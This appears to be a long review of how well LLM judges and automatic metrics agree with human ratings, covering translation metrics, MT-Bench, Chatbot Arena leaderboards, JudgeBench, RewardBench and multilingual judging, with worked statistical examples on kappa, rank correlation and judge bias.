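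A bigger problem with using this result to validate the rest of *Hy-MT3* is that, when the report compares translation models, TransRubric's scores come from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5 instead of Gemini, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also one of the models compared. In its reasoning mode, it has the highest average TransRubric score, about two points ahead of the next model, but only the fourth-highest score from GEMBA, which uses a different judge. DeepSeek may be very good at translation, but a judge's preference for its own output could produce the same pattern.

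### Comparing two translations at once

LLM judges often give similar translations the same score. An alternative is to show them two translations and ask which is better. WMT collected human judgements in a similar way from 2008 to 2016, when its annotators ranked five translations of each sentence from best to worst, according to *FiRE* (2026). Most later tests of pairwise metrics have had to derive their pairs from scores that annotators gave to individual translations, or create them by inserting errors into correct translations.

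Trained metrics can use the same idea. Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post (2026) trained PEAR, a metric that takes a source and two translations and scores one relative to the other, without a reference. To test whether the comparison itself helps, they also used the same data and underlying models to train metrics that score one translation at a time. PEAR did better than these on the WMT 2024 data. It also beat much larger metrics, including some that use references.

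This is good evidence that comparing translations helps, because the two versions differ in little else. The 2025 competition offers weaker support. Polycand-2, a reference-free metric that considers two alternative translations alongside the one it is scoring, got 0.626 on systems and 0.506 on segments. COMETKiwi, which considers only one translation, got 0.526 and 0.484, but the two metrics also differ in their training data.

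PEAR can also choose a translation system's final output. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system generates many candidate translations, compares each with the others and selects the one with the best average result. Fifty candidates make 1,225 pairs, so a small metric is more practical than a large language model. But any metric used this way becomes a poor choice for evaluating the resulting system, for the same reason as COMET.

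*Beyond Prompts* (2026), a more recent study of LLM evaluators, also uses pairs, testing whether evaluators identify the better of two translations of the same source in WMT data from 2024 and 2025. The best set-up did this more accurately than individual human assessors. The study also tests whether evaluators mark the right errors, which is much harder. In one set of results, GEMBA's error-marking version found 20.8% of the errors that annotators had marked, and 39.6% of its own marks were correct. An evaluator can thus be useful for choosing a translation without reliably identifying its errors.

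### Accuracy and fluency

Researchers distinguish how fully a translation preserves the original's meaning (adequacy, or accuracy) from how well it reads (fluency). One translation may preserve every detail in clumsy prose while another reads beautifully but gets a detail wrong, so the choice between them depends on which quality matters more. A single human score combines the two, and it isn't always clear how much weight each gets.

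*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-annotated eight systems' English–Russian translations from WMT 2024, scoring accuracy and fluency separately. In WMT's original ESA ratings of the same sample, seven of the eight systems were statistically indistinguishable. The study finds that rankings differ between protocols and argues that both ESA and MQM strongly favour accuracy. If so, WMT competitions give a metric less credit for recognising natural prose than readers who care about style would.

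*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) addresses this by making the balance between adequacy and fluency an explicit parameter in meta-evaluation. A simple weighted score shows why this matters. Let A be a system's penalty for adequacy errors, F its penalty for fluency errors and w the weight given to adequacy:

total penalty = w × A + (1 − w) × F

In the invented example below, the system with the lowest total is best.

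| System | A | F | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 30 | 20 | 14 |
| Y | 20 | 12 | 16 | 18.4 |
| Z | 24 | 4 | 14 | 20 |

With equal weights, Z ranks first, Y second and X last. With 80% of the weight on adequacy, the order is reversed. A metric that measured only adequacy would rank the systems X, Y, Z, so its pairwise accuracy would be 0 against the first set of gold labels and 1 against the second.

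Ordinary MQM has no such parameter. It adds up the penalties for all errors, so the balance depends on which errors the competing systems make. If they differ mainly in mistranslations, the ranking will mostly reflect adequacy, and a year with more accurate systems could favour different metrics. LLM judges may have an advantage because their prompts can state which quality matters more. A trained metric learns the balance in its training ratings, and changing that balance usually means retraining.

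## Human preferences between chatbot answers, and rankings of models

Annotators can check a translation against its source, but most questions people ask chatbots have many good answers and nothing to check them against. Researchers therefore usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. The best-known result about LLM judges, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, comes from such a test.

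### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. In one, the model must write a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. Six models answered all 80 questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each compared answers to at least 20 questions, which gave about 3,000 votes.

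The study measures agreement in two ways. The first includes ties, and treats GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changes when the order of the answers is reversed. The second includes only the comparisons in which both judges picked a winner. The figures in brackets are corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa, but with expected agreement fixed at 1/3 for three possible verdicts and 1/2 for two.

| Counting | Turn | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
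|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | First | 66% (0.49) | 63% (0.45) |
| With ties | Second | 66% (0.49) | 67% (0.51) |
| Without ties | First | 85% (0.70) | 81% (0.62) |
| Without ties | Second | 85% (0.70) | 82% (0.64) |

The published vote counts also allow an estimate of kappa. On the first turn, GPT-4 and a person gave the same verdict in about 886 of 1,343 comparisons. Both picked a winner in 859 comparisons and agreed on about 730 of those, so the other 156 agreements must be ties. Assuming the first and second answers win equally often, kappa with ties included is about 0.48 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.43 between two people.

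GPT-4 and the person agreed in 66% of all comparisons, but in 85% of those where both had a clear preference, which made up 64% of the total. The 19-point gap arises because at least one of them saw no winner in the other 484 comparisons, and they agreed on only about a third of these.

GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, but this difference is too small to mean much. Its standard error is about 2 points even if the votes are treated as independent, which they are not, because each person voted many times. On the second turn with ties included, two people agreed slightly more often than GPT-4 and a person did. The data support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other on these questions.

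When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. These figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 was right, because the raters had just read an argument for one side.

The choice of models has a larger effect on the agreement rate. On the ten-point scale that GPT-4 used to grade single answers, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.6 and GPT-4 itself 9.0, so many of the comparisons were easy. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different win rates. If the six models had been similar in quality, overall agreement would probably have been closer to 70% than to the well-known 85%.

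### Agreement on Chatbot Arena votes

Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. Including ties, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. GPT-4's advantage came mostly from reversing its verdict less often when the answers swapped places, since reversals were counted as ties.

Newer judges agree much less with newer votes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models compare answers from 4,000 Arena battles that users had voted on between April and July 2025. Cohen's kappa between a judge's choices and the users' votes ranged from 0.05 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

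The way they counted ties makes these figures look worse. They excluded battles that users called a tie but kept the judges' ties, so every tie by a judge counts as a disagreement. If users chose the first and second answers equally often, the kappas imply that when Luna picked a winner, it agreed with the user 54% of the time, and Flash-Lite 70%. The comparable figure for GPT-4 in 2023 was 87%.

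A likely reason is that the battles became harder. All nine models in them, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, usually give acceptable answers, so votes depend more on taste. The judges are unlikely to have become worse. Han and Kim also describe the Arena team's analysis of 1,460 English battles from 2026, in which the voter agreed with the judges only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve judges chose the same answer.

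Judges could all agree and still be wrong. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that judges often agree because they respond to the same surface features, and that giving them a shared rubric can inflate their agreement further. If the judges all disagree with a battle's only voter, researchers can't tell whether they share a bias or the voter has an unusual preference.

### From verdicts to a leaderboard

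Most users of LLM judges want to know which model is better overall, so errors on single answers matter to them only if they change the ranking. The popular AlpacaEval leaderboard has a judge compare each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 preview from November 2023, and the model's score is its win rate. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 as the judge and another version of GPT-4 as the baseline, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024).

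Chatbot Arena has no fixed reference, because users vote on many different pairs of models. It combines the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a score s_i such that:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

If A's score is 0.69 above B's, A should win two-thirds of their battles. If B is also 0.69 above C, A should beat C 80% of the time. The site can therefore compare two models that have had few battles with each other, as long as battles with other models link them.

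Developers usually validate an automatic leaderboard by correlating its results with Chatbot Arena's. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) lists the correlations several leaderboards reported: a Spearman correlation of 0.98 for AlpacaEval, and Pearson correlations of 0.95 for WildBench and 0.91 for Arena-Hard.

A leaderboard can reach such figures without being able to tell the best models apart. Suppose ten models differ so much that any sensible judge orders them correctly, except for the top three. Of the 45 pairs, only the three among the top models are in doubt. If the judge gets all three backwards:

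τ = (42 − 3)/45 = 0.87

ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/(10 × 99) = 0.95

A judge that orders the top three of ten models at random, and the rest correctly, averages a τ of 0.93 and a ρ of 0.98. But someone choosing the best model, or checking whether a new one has taken the lead, cares only about the three pairs that this judge orders at random.

### Close pairs of models

Xu and colleagues tested whether real leaderboards have this problem. They recomputed Kendall's τ against Chatbot Arena using only pairs of models whose scores on the automatic leaderboard were close.

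| Leaderboard | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Its τ with Chatbot Arena is 0.869, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rank about 93% of all pairs of models in the same order. They agree on only about 60% of pairs within 2 points of each other. For MT-Bench, τ fell from 0.788 to 0.349 on pairs within half a point.

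Xu and colleagues chose to highlight 2 points, or half a point for MT-Bench, because recent papers typically report improvements of about that size. They also found that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a way of training models on comparisons between answers, reported only AlpacaEval results. Many of the improvements in those papers may therefore be too small to establish from the leaderboard.

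Some caution is needed with the exact figures. Xu and colleagues chose pairs by their scores on the automatic leaderboard, so the close pairs include some that Chatbot Arena voters separated clearly. Other pairs will also be close on Chatbot Arena. The human order of those pairs is uncertain, so even a perfect judge would fall short of 1 on them.

Some results must also rest on very few pairs, almost certainly including the τ of exactly −1 for pairs within 0.3 points on MixEval-Hard, another benchmark in the study. Developers also often compare two versions of one model, while most pairs on a public leaderboard are different models from different companies. Two versions may be harder to tell apart because their answers are more alike, or easier because they differ in fewer irrelevant ways.

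### The effect of a single reference model

A fixed reference can also make models hard to rank. If the reference beats two models on every prompt, both have a win rate of zero, even if one is clearly better than the other.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how quickly win rates become less informative before that point. Suppose one model's score is 0.5 higher than another's. Against a reference as good as the better model, they win 50% and 38% of comparisons. Against a reference 3 points above the better model, they win 4.7% and 2.9%. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the difference between their win rates is about five standard errors in the first case and about two in the second, if the win rates are treated as independent.

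Xu and colleagues first looked at the effect without an LLM judge. They used 55,000 human votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena to rank the models by their win rates against one reference model at a time. Kendall's τ between these rankings and Chatbot Arena's usual ranking ranged from 0.58 with Claude Instant 1 as the reference to 0.40 with the GPT-4 preview that AlpacaEval uses.

Part of this disagreement comes from using fewer votes, since each reference took part in only 3,400 to 7,400 battles. But the GPT-4 preview had the most battles of the ten references tested and still had the lowest correlation. It was better than the others at ranking models in the top quarter, which includes the preview itself, and worse at ranking most of the rest.

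Changing the reference did little to help AlpacaEval separate close models. With 20 references of different strengths, the average τ was between 0.71 and 0.75 on all pairs, but between −0.01 and 0.14 on pairs within 2 points of each other. WildBench looked more promising. Averaging results from three references gave a τ of 0.455 on such close pairs, compared with zero or less for each reference alone. However, averaging tripled the number of judgements, and WildBench probably had fewer than 15 pairs that close. When Xu and colleagues mixed references on AlpacaEval without increasing the number of judgements, they found no consistent improvement.

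### JuStRank

Leaderboard studies usually test one judge with one prompt. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) compared 48 judges. Each judge scored 63 models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking of models with Chatbot Arena's ranking on difficult English prompts. Eight of the judges were reward models, which developers train on human or machine preferences to give an answer a single score. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways.

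| Judge | How it scored answers | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Five labels, "very bad" to "very good" | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Comparison with an answer by GPT-4 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 to 100 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 to 100 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probability of calling the answer good | 0.78 |

GPT-4o did only about as well here as an open model and a reward model with just 8 billion parameters. How the judge was prompted mattered nearly as much as which language model was used. Asking for scores or labels generally worked better than asking for comparisons with a fixed answer, although GPT-4o was an exception.

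These values are somewhat optimistic. Gera and colleagues also tried four ways of combining the scores into a ranking, and the table gives each model's best result. This is the best of 16 results for a language model and of four for a reward model, so the comparison if anything favours the language models. The 63 models also vary widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, as in the ten-model example.

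Gera and colleagues compared their results with judges' scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. Judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in the prompts, or from developers tuning reward models to do well on RewardBench, but it also has a mathematical cause.

### When errors average out

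A common defence of LLM judges is that mistakes on single answers cancel out over hundreds of prompts. Let w be the share of prompts on which model A's answer is really better than model B's. Suppose there are no ties and the judge is right with probability a, whichever model wrote the better answer. A's expected win rate is then:

wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

With w = 0.55 and a = 0.7, A wins 52% of the verdicts, so the judge's errors shrink A's margin above 50% from 5 points to 2. Given enough prompts, any judge that is right more than half the time will still rank A first. For a 95% chance of getting the order right, a perfect judge needs about 270 prompts and this one needs about 1,700.

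A judge that is right 90% of the time can still rank two models wrongly if all its mistakes favour B. If A has the better answer on 55 of 100 prompts and the judge awards ten of those to B, A wins only 45% of the verdicts. The more accurate judge therefore ranks B first, and adding more prompts only makes the wrong result look more certain.

A judge's errors average out in a ranking if they are equally likely whichever model wrote the better answer. A bias towards one model does not change the ranking if it is smaller than the gap between the models. This helps explain why a biased judge can reproduce a leaderboard of very unequal models but fail to rank the top few correctly. In translation competitions, GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking systems in 2025, even though it did much less well on single translations.

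*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that if a judge treats every model the same way, its scores identify the correct ranking when there are two score levels, but not necessarily when there are three or more. For example, suppose answers are scored from 1 to 3. All of model X's answers deserve a 2, while 40% of model Y's deserve a 1 and 60% deserve a 3, so Y should have the higher average, 2.2 against 2. A judge that gives a 3 to every answer deserving a 2, and is otherwise correct, applies the same rule to both models but wrongly ranks X above Y, with averages of 3 and 2.2.

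Gera and colleagues looked for bias towards particular models by comparing each judge's win rates with human win rates. They first allowed for decisiveness, their term for a judge's tendency to exaggerate the gap between models without changing their order. For example, when people preferred one model to another about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often chose it more than 90% of the time. Decisiveness can reduce the number of prompts needed to rank the models.

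After correction for decisiveness, the judges shared some biases. Many ranked Athene-70B first, and their median rank for a GPT-4 model from June 2023 was 38th, compared with 27th on Chatbot Arena. Judges ranked the models more accurately if they were more decisive (r = 0.55) and less accurately if their biases were more uneven (r = −0.56). They were biased towards their own model only in some cases.

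Some of the apparent bias could come from a difference in prompts. The judges scored answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, while people voted on answers to other prompts, which Gera and colleagues assumed to be similar. The judges would seem to favour a model that does unusually well on the Arena-Hard prompts.

### People and judges on the same battles

Han and Kim's study avoids this problem because the judges saw exactly the answers that users had voted on. It covers nine models, and Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses in advance. They expected the judges to disagree with users on many single battles but still rank the models similarly. They predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

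| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's τ | Pairs still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 of 23 |

The last column covers the 23 pairs of models for which users had a reasonably clear preference. Han and Kim drew repeated random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts, and counted a pair as resolved once at least 95% of the samples of one size put the two models in the same order as the full set of votes.

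Flash-Lite and Haiku had only modest agreement on single battles, but their errors averaged out. 25 verdicts were enough to resolve 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed larger samples for eight. The other three judges left between a quarter and two-thirds of the pairs unresolved even at the largest samples. For those pairs, the judge's overall preference was wrong or too close to even, so more verdicts were unlikely to help much.

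Luna, made by OpenAI, scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than users did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. All five judges scored Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than users did, so the biases were not simply towards a judge's own provider.

Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so its results may understate its ability. Rank correlations over nine models are also imprecise. A τ of 0.89 means that 34 of the 36 pairs of models are in the right order, and 0.67 means that 30 are, so the best judges and the middling ones differ by only four pairs. Users vote for the answers they like, so Opus's lower agreement with the votes doesn't prove that it judged the answers worse than Haiku did.

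Researchers without human labels often check a result by repeating it with another judge. Han and Kim found that this catches a bad judge but does little else. The judge Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs, seven of them correct. When Haiku also had to agree, eight conclusions remained, seven of them correct, and the other 15 pairs were left undecided. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong.

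Combining judges has similar limits. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which ranks models on marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often reordered the models, and that Spearman correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or less. It recommends using judges from several companies and taking a majority vote or median rank. In Han and Kim's study, a majority vote of the five judges had a τ of 0.78, better than three of the judges and worse than two. A majority vote is therefore sensible when the best judge is unknown. A small set of human labels could be used to identify the best judge, and would also give some warning if none of them suits the task.

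*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) makes a related recommendation for search engines, where LLM judges label documents as relevant or not. It advises researchers to measure agreement on single labels as well as on system rankings, because a judge can rank today's systems well and still make labeling errors that would put a new system at a disadvantage.

### A judge trained on the votes

Training a judge on votes is another way to reduce its mismatch with voters. In July 2026, Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, introduced AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of its votes. The company reports that AutoEval predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models do. AutoEval resembles the trained metrics used to evaluate translation.

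Arena trained a version of AutoEval on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from live votes. It chose the better model in every pair more than 15 points apart on Arena's scale, and in over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart. Even live votes couldn't separate models within 5 points of each other.

These results suggest that AutoEval can detect much smaller differences than AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. But its scores come from live prompts on the same site and rely on human votes for the rival models, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. It also learns whatever biases the voters have.

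### Judging in other languages

MT-Bench and JuStRank both used English. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that tested judges on open-ended answers in ten languages and on summaries in fourteen. The summaries condensed product and restaurant reviews, most of which were in a different language from the summary. Judges received the same instructions as the human raters and gave separate scores from 1 to 7 for criteria such as naturalness and coherence.

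The organisers ran 20 language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and several with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Results across the whole task varied considerably by language, and the organisers conclude that reliable evaluation remains a problem. The separate criteria help because a chatbot can follow an instruction correctly while writing stilted Czech or Hindi, and a single preference vote would not show which of the two a judge had missed.

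Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether a judge reaches the same verdicts across languages in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They ran five models on five tasks covering 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, was only about 0.3. A judge whose verdict changes with the language must be wrong in at least one of them, so a good result in English is not enough to justify using the judge in other languages.

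Han and Kim's results are more encouraging. Four of their five judges had slightly higher kappas on the 1,471 non-English battles than on the English ones, even though the judging prompt was in English. Flash-Lite, for example, had a kappa of 0.33 on the non-English battles and 0.29 on the English ones. But they grouped all the other languages together, so poor judging in languages with few battles might not show up in these kappas.

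## Tests in which the right verdict is known in advance

When a judge and a voter disagree about two chatbot answers, it is often impossible to tell which is wrong. Some researchers avoid this problem by building test items whose correct verdict doesn't depend on taste. They pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, or deliberately damage a good text, and then check whether the judge rates the flawed text lower.

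### Pairs with one correct answer

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one output follows the instruction and the other doesn't. A hundred pairs come from existing preference data, which the researchers filtered and edited until one output was objectively better. They designed the other 319 to mislead the judge. For the largest group, they had a weak model answer the instruction and paired its output with a good answer to a similar but different instruction. If the instruction asked for a short poem about autumn, the wrong output might be a polished essay about autumn. They threw out candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand.

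GPT-4 with a plain prompt was right on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones. Two experts who judged 60 of the misleading pairs agreed on 57, so ambiguous pairs must have been rare. ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did about as well as chance or worse, though the filtering put ChatGPT at a disadvantage.

Adding a few rules to the prompt, such as putting instruction-following first, raised GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. Accuracy rose to 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and its own answer before judging. But it was only 76.6% when GPT-4 had the rules and wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. Zeng and colleagues observed that this reasoning often favoured the more polished output.

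LLMBar tests whether a judge notices that an answer doesn't do what was asked. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) test whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones on hard questions. They took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems with known answers, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. When it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which gave 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge gets little help from style and can't favour its own answer over another model's.

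Each judge sees a pair of answers in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the correct one both times, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that had it write its own answer first. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would get credit only 25% of the time, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh in calling the 50.9% no better than guessing. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with o1-preview scoring 75.4% and o3-mini scoring 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

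GPT-4o was hardly better at judging the answers than at solving the problems itself, which it did correctly 54.6% of the time. It was more accurate as a judge than as a solver in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%), but less accurate in programming (59.5% against 73.8%).

Building the pairs from GPT-4o's mistakes also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, since it was unsure about all of these questions. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

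| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude scored 7.7 points higher than GPT-4o on GPT-4o's pairs and 9.1 points lower on Claude's own pairs. If each model loses the same number of points on its own pairs, that loss is about 8 points, and the two are almost equally good judges. GPT-4o's score on the main set therefore probably understates its judging ability compared with other models.

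*RewardBench* is an older and larger set of answer pairs that covers chat, reasoning and safety. One answer in each pair is better because the other has a subtle but verifiable flaw, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts the judge must find the one right answer among four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

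The researchers established the right answer differently in each domain. For constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", they used code to check whether an answer complied. For mathematics, they took the majority answer of several models and then verified every item by hand. For factual questions, GPT-4o labelled the four answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate one, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. If both models made the same mistake, a judge that avoids it is marked wrong.

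Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best general-purpose judge in the published list of leading models (79.5%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (77.7%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). The list ends at 72.5% and includes no OpenAI model. Scores have since risen, and *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists 89% to 95% for seven newer open models.

### Texts damaged on purpose

Questions with checkable answers do not help to test metrics for translation or summarisation. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) instead have a language model damage a human-written reference to several known degrees. They then score the damaged versions with each metric and measure how closely the scores follow the degree of damage. The method needs no human ratings, which exist mostly for English.

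The method was tested on translation, summarisation and question answering by ranking metrics once with the synthetic data and once with human ratings, then correlating the two rankings. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for question answering in several languages, so in those cases the method can order metrics much as human ratings would.

This design may make some metrics look better than they are, though. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, the damaged text starts as a copy of the reference, so almost any change lowers its word overlap with the reference. This makes the test easier for BLEU and chrF than scoring real translations. Deliberate errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Malik and colleagues built their factual items, trained judges had more trouble with wrong answers that models had produced naturally than with wrong answers that models had written on request.

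### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the same 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, and on JudgeBench and RewardBench, which have known right answers. They collected about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026. The table shows Cohen's kappa for some of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
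|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |

On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 is only 0.006 ahead of GPT-4o, which came out almost two years earlier. On JudgeBench, its kappa is about twice GPT-4o's, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are well ahead of both. MT-Bench leaves little room for improvement because two people's votes there agree with a kappa of only about 0.43. Anyone who looked only at MT-Bench would therefore underestimate how much judges have improved.

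Judges' rankings change a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B is 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. This is partly because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the only judges in the top four on all three benchmarks.

JudgeBench clearly separates weak judges from strong ones, but some of its finer comparisons are doubtful. GPT-4o is at a disadvantage when judging pairs it wrote itself. With 350 pairs, the gap between Opus and Gemini is too small to show which is better, and Gemini has the higher raw agreement.

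Reasoning settings are a bigger problem. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off for most of the models that have it, including GPT-5.4, to make the judges comparable. But they merely capped it for Gemini 3.1 Pro and left it on for GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7. GPT-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, beat GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench by 0.687 to 0.606. The settings may explain this, given how well reasoning models did in Tan and colleagues' tests. The study also used only one prompt template and only English text.

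RewardBench's standard loading script puts the right answer first in every pair. Expected agreement therefore equals observed agreement, and kappa is zero for every judge. A judge that always picked the first answer would also have perfect accuracy. Norman and colleagues solved both problems by shuffling the order separately for each pair.

### How far raw agreement overstates kappa

Norman and colleagues' first finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but it is too large for that. When there are two equally common verdicts, expected agreement is 0.5, and for an observed agreement of a:

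κ = (a − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2a − 1

The gap between agreement and kappa is then 1 − a. Agreement on MT-Bench ranged from 0.788 to 0.851, so chance should produce a gap of 15 to 21 points. The next table applies the formula to some of the reported figures.

| Judge and benchmark | Agreement | Kappa from the formula | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.883 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 0.667 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
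| GPT-5.4, JudgeBench | 0.812 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.832 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MT-Bench | 0.849 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The formula works well for most judges on the two benchmarks with known answers, but on MT-Bench the reported kappas are about 0.2 lower than it predicts. The largest discrepancy outside MT-Bench is 0.09, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench.

Ties are the likely explanation. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (first, second or tie), but according to the paper's appendix, the agreement figures leave out ties. The appendix does not specify which items kappa covers. If kappa includes ties and expected agreement is 1/3, Gemini's 0.511 implies that it agreed with people on 67% of all items. That is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on MT-Bench in 2023 with ties included. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time.

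Lopsided verdicts could also lower kappa, but two-way verdicts would give 0.511 only if one side won about 81% of the comparisons, and Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced. They also write that when expected agreement is 1/3, an agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48, but the formula for kappa gives 0.70 to 0.78.

So only about half of the reported gap seems to be due to chance, and the rest to computing the two figures on different items. This does not affect the comparison between judges, since every judge's kappa is computed on the same basis. Reporting kappa is still good advice. Norman and colleagues plan to release all the individual verdicts, which would let others check this.

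### Preferences in seven languages

LLMBar, JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench are in English, and a test of correct answers can't show whether a judge recognises natural prose. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve judges with people in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Its 2,205 pairs have no known right answer. For each pair, one trained annotator chose the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Another person reviewed the work.

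Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human label 68.8% of the time. It was the only one of the twelve judges to beat the 66.0% scored by a baseline that always gives the most common label. The judges' main fault was picking a winner where people saw a tie. Annotators called 95% of the safety comparisons ties, but on safety in Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini almost always chose one response and matched the annotators only 6% of the time. These ties make the baseline hard to beat, but nine judges beat it on a measure that gives the three possible verdicts equal weight.

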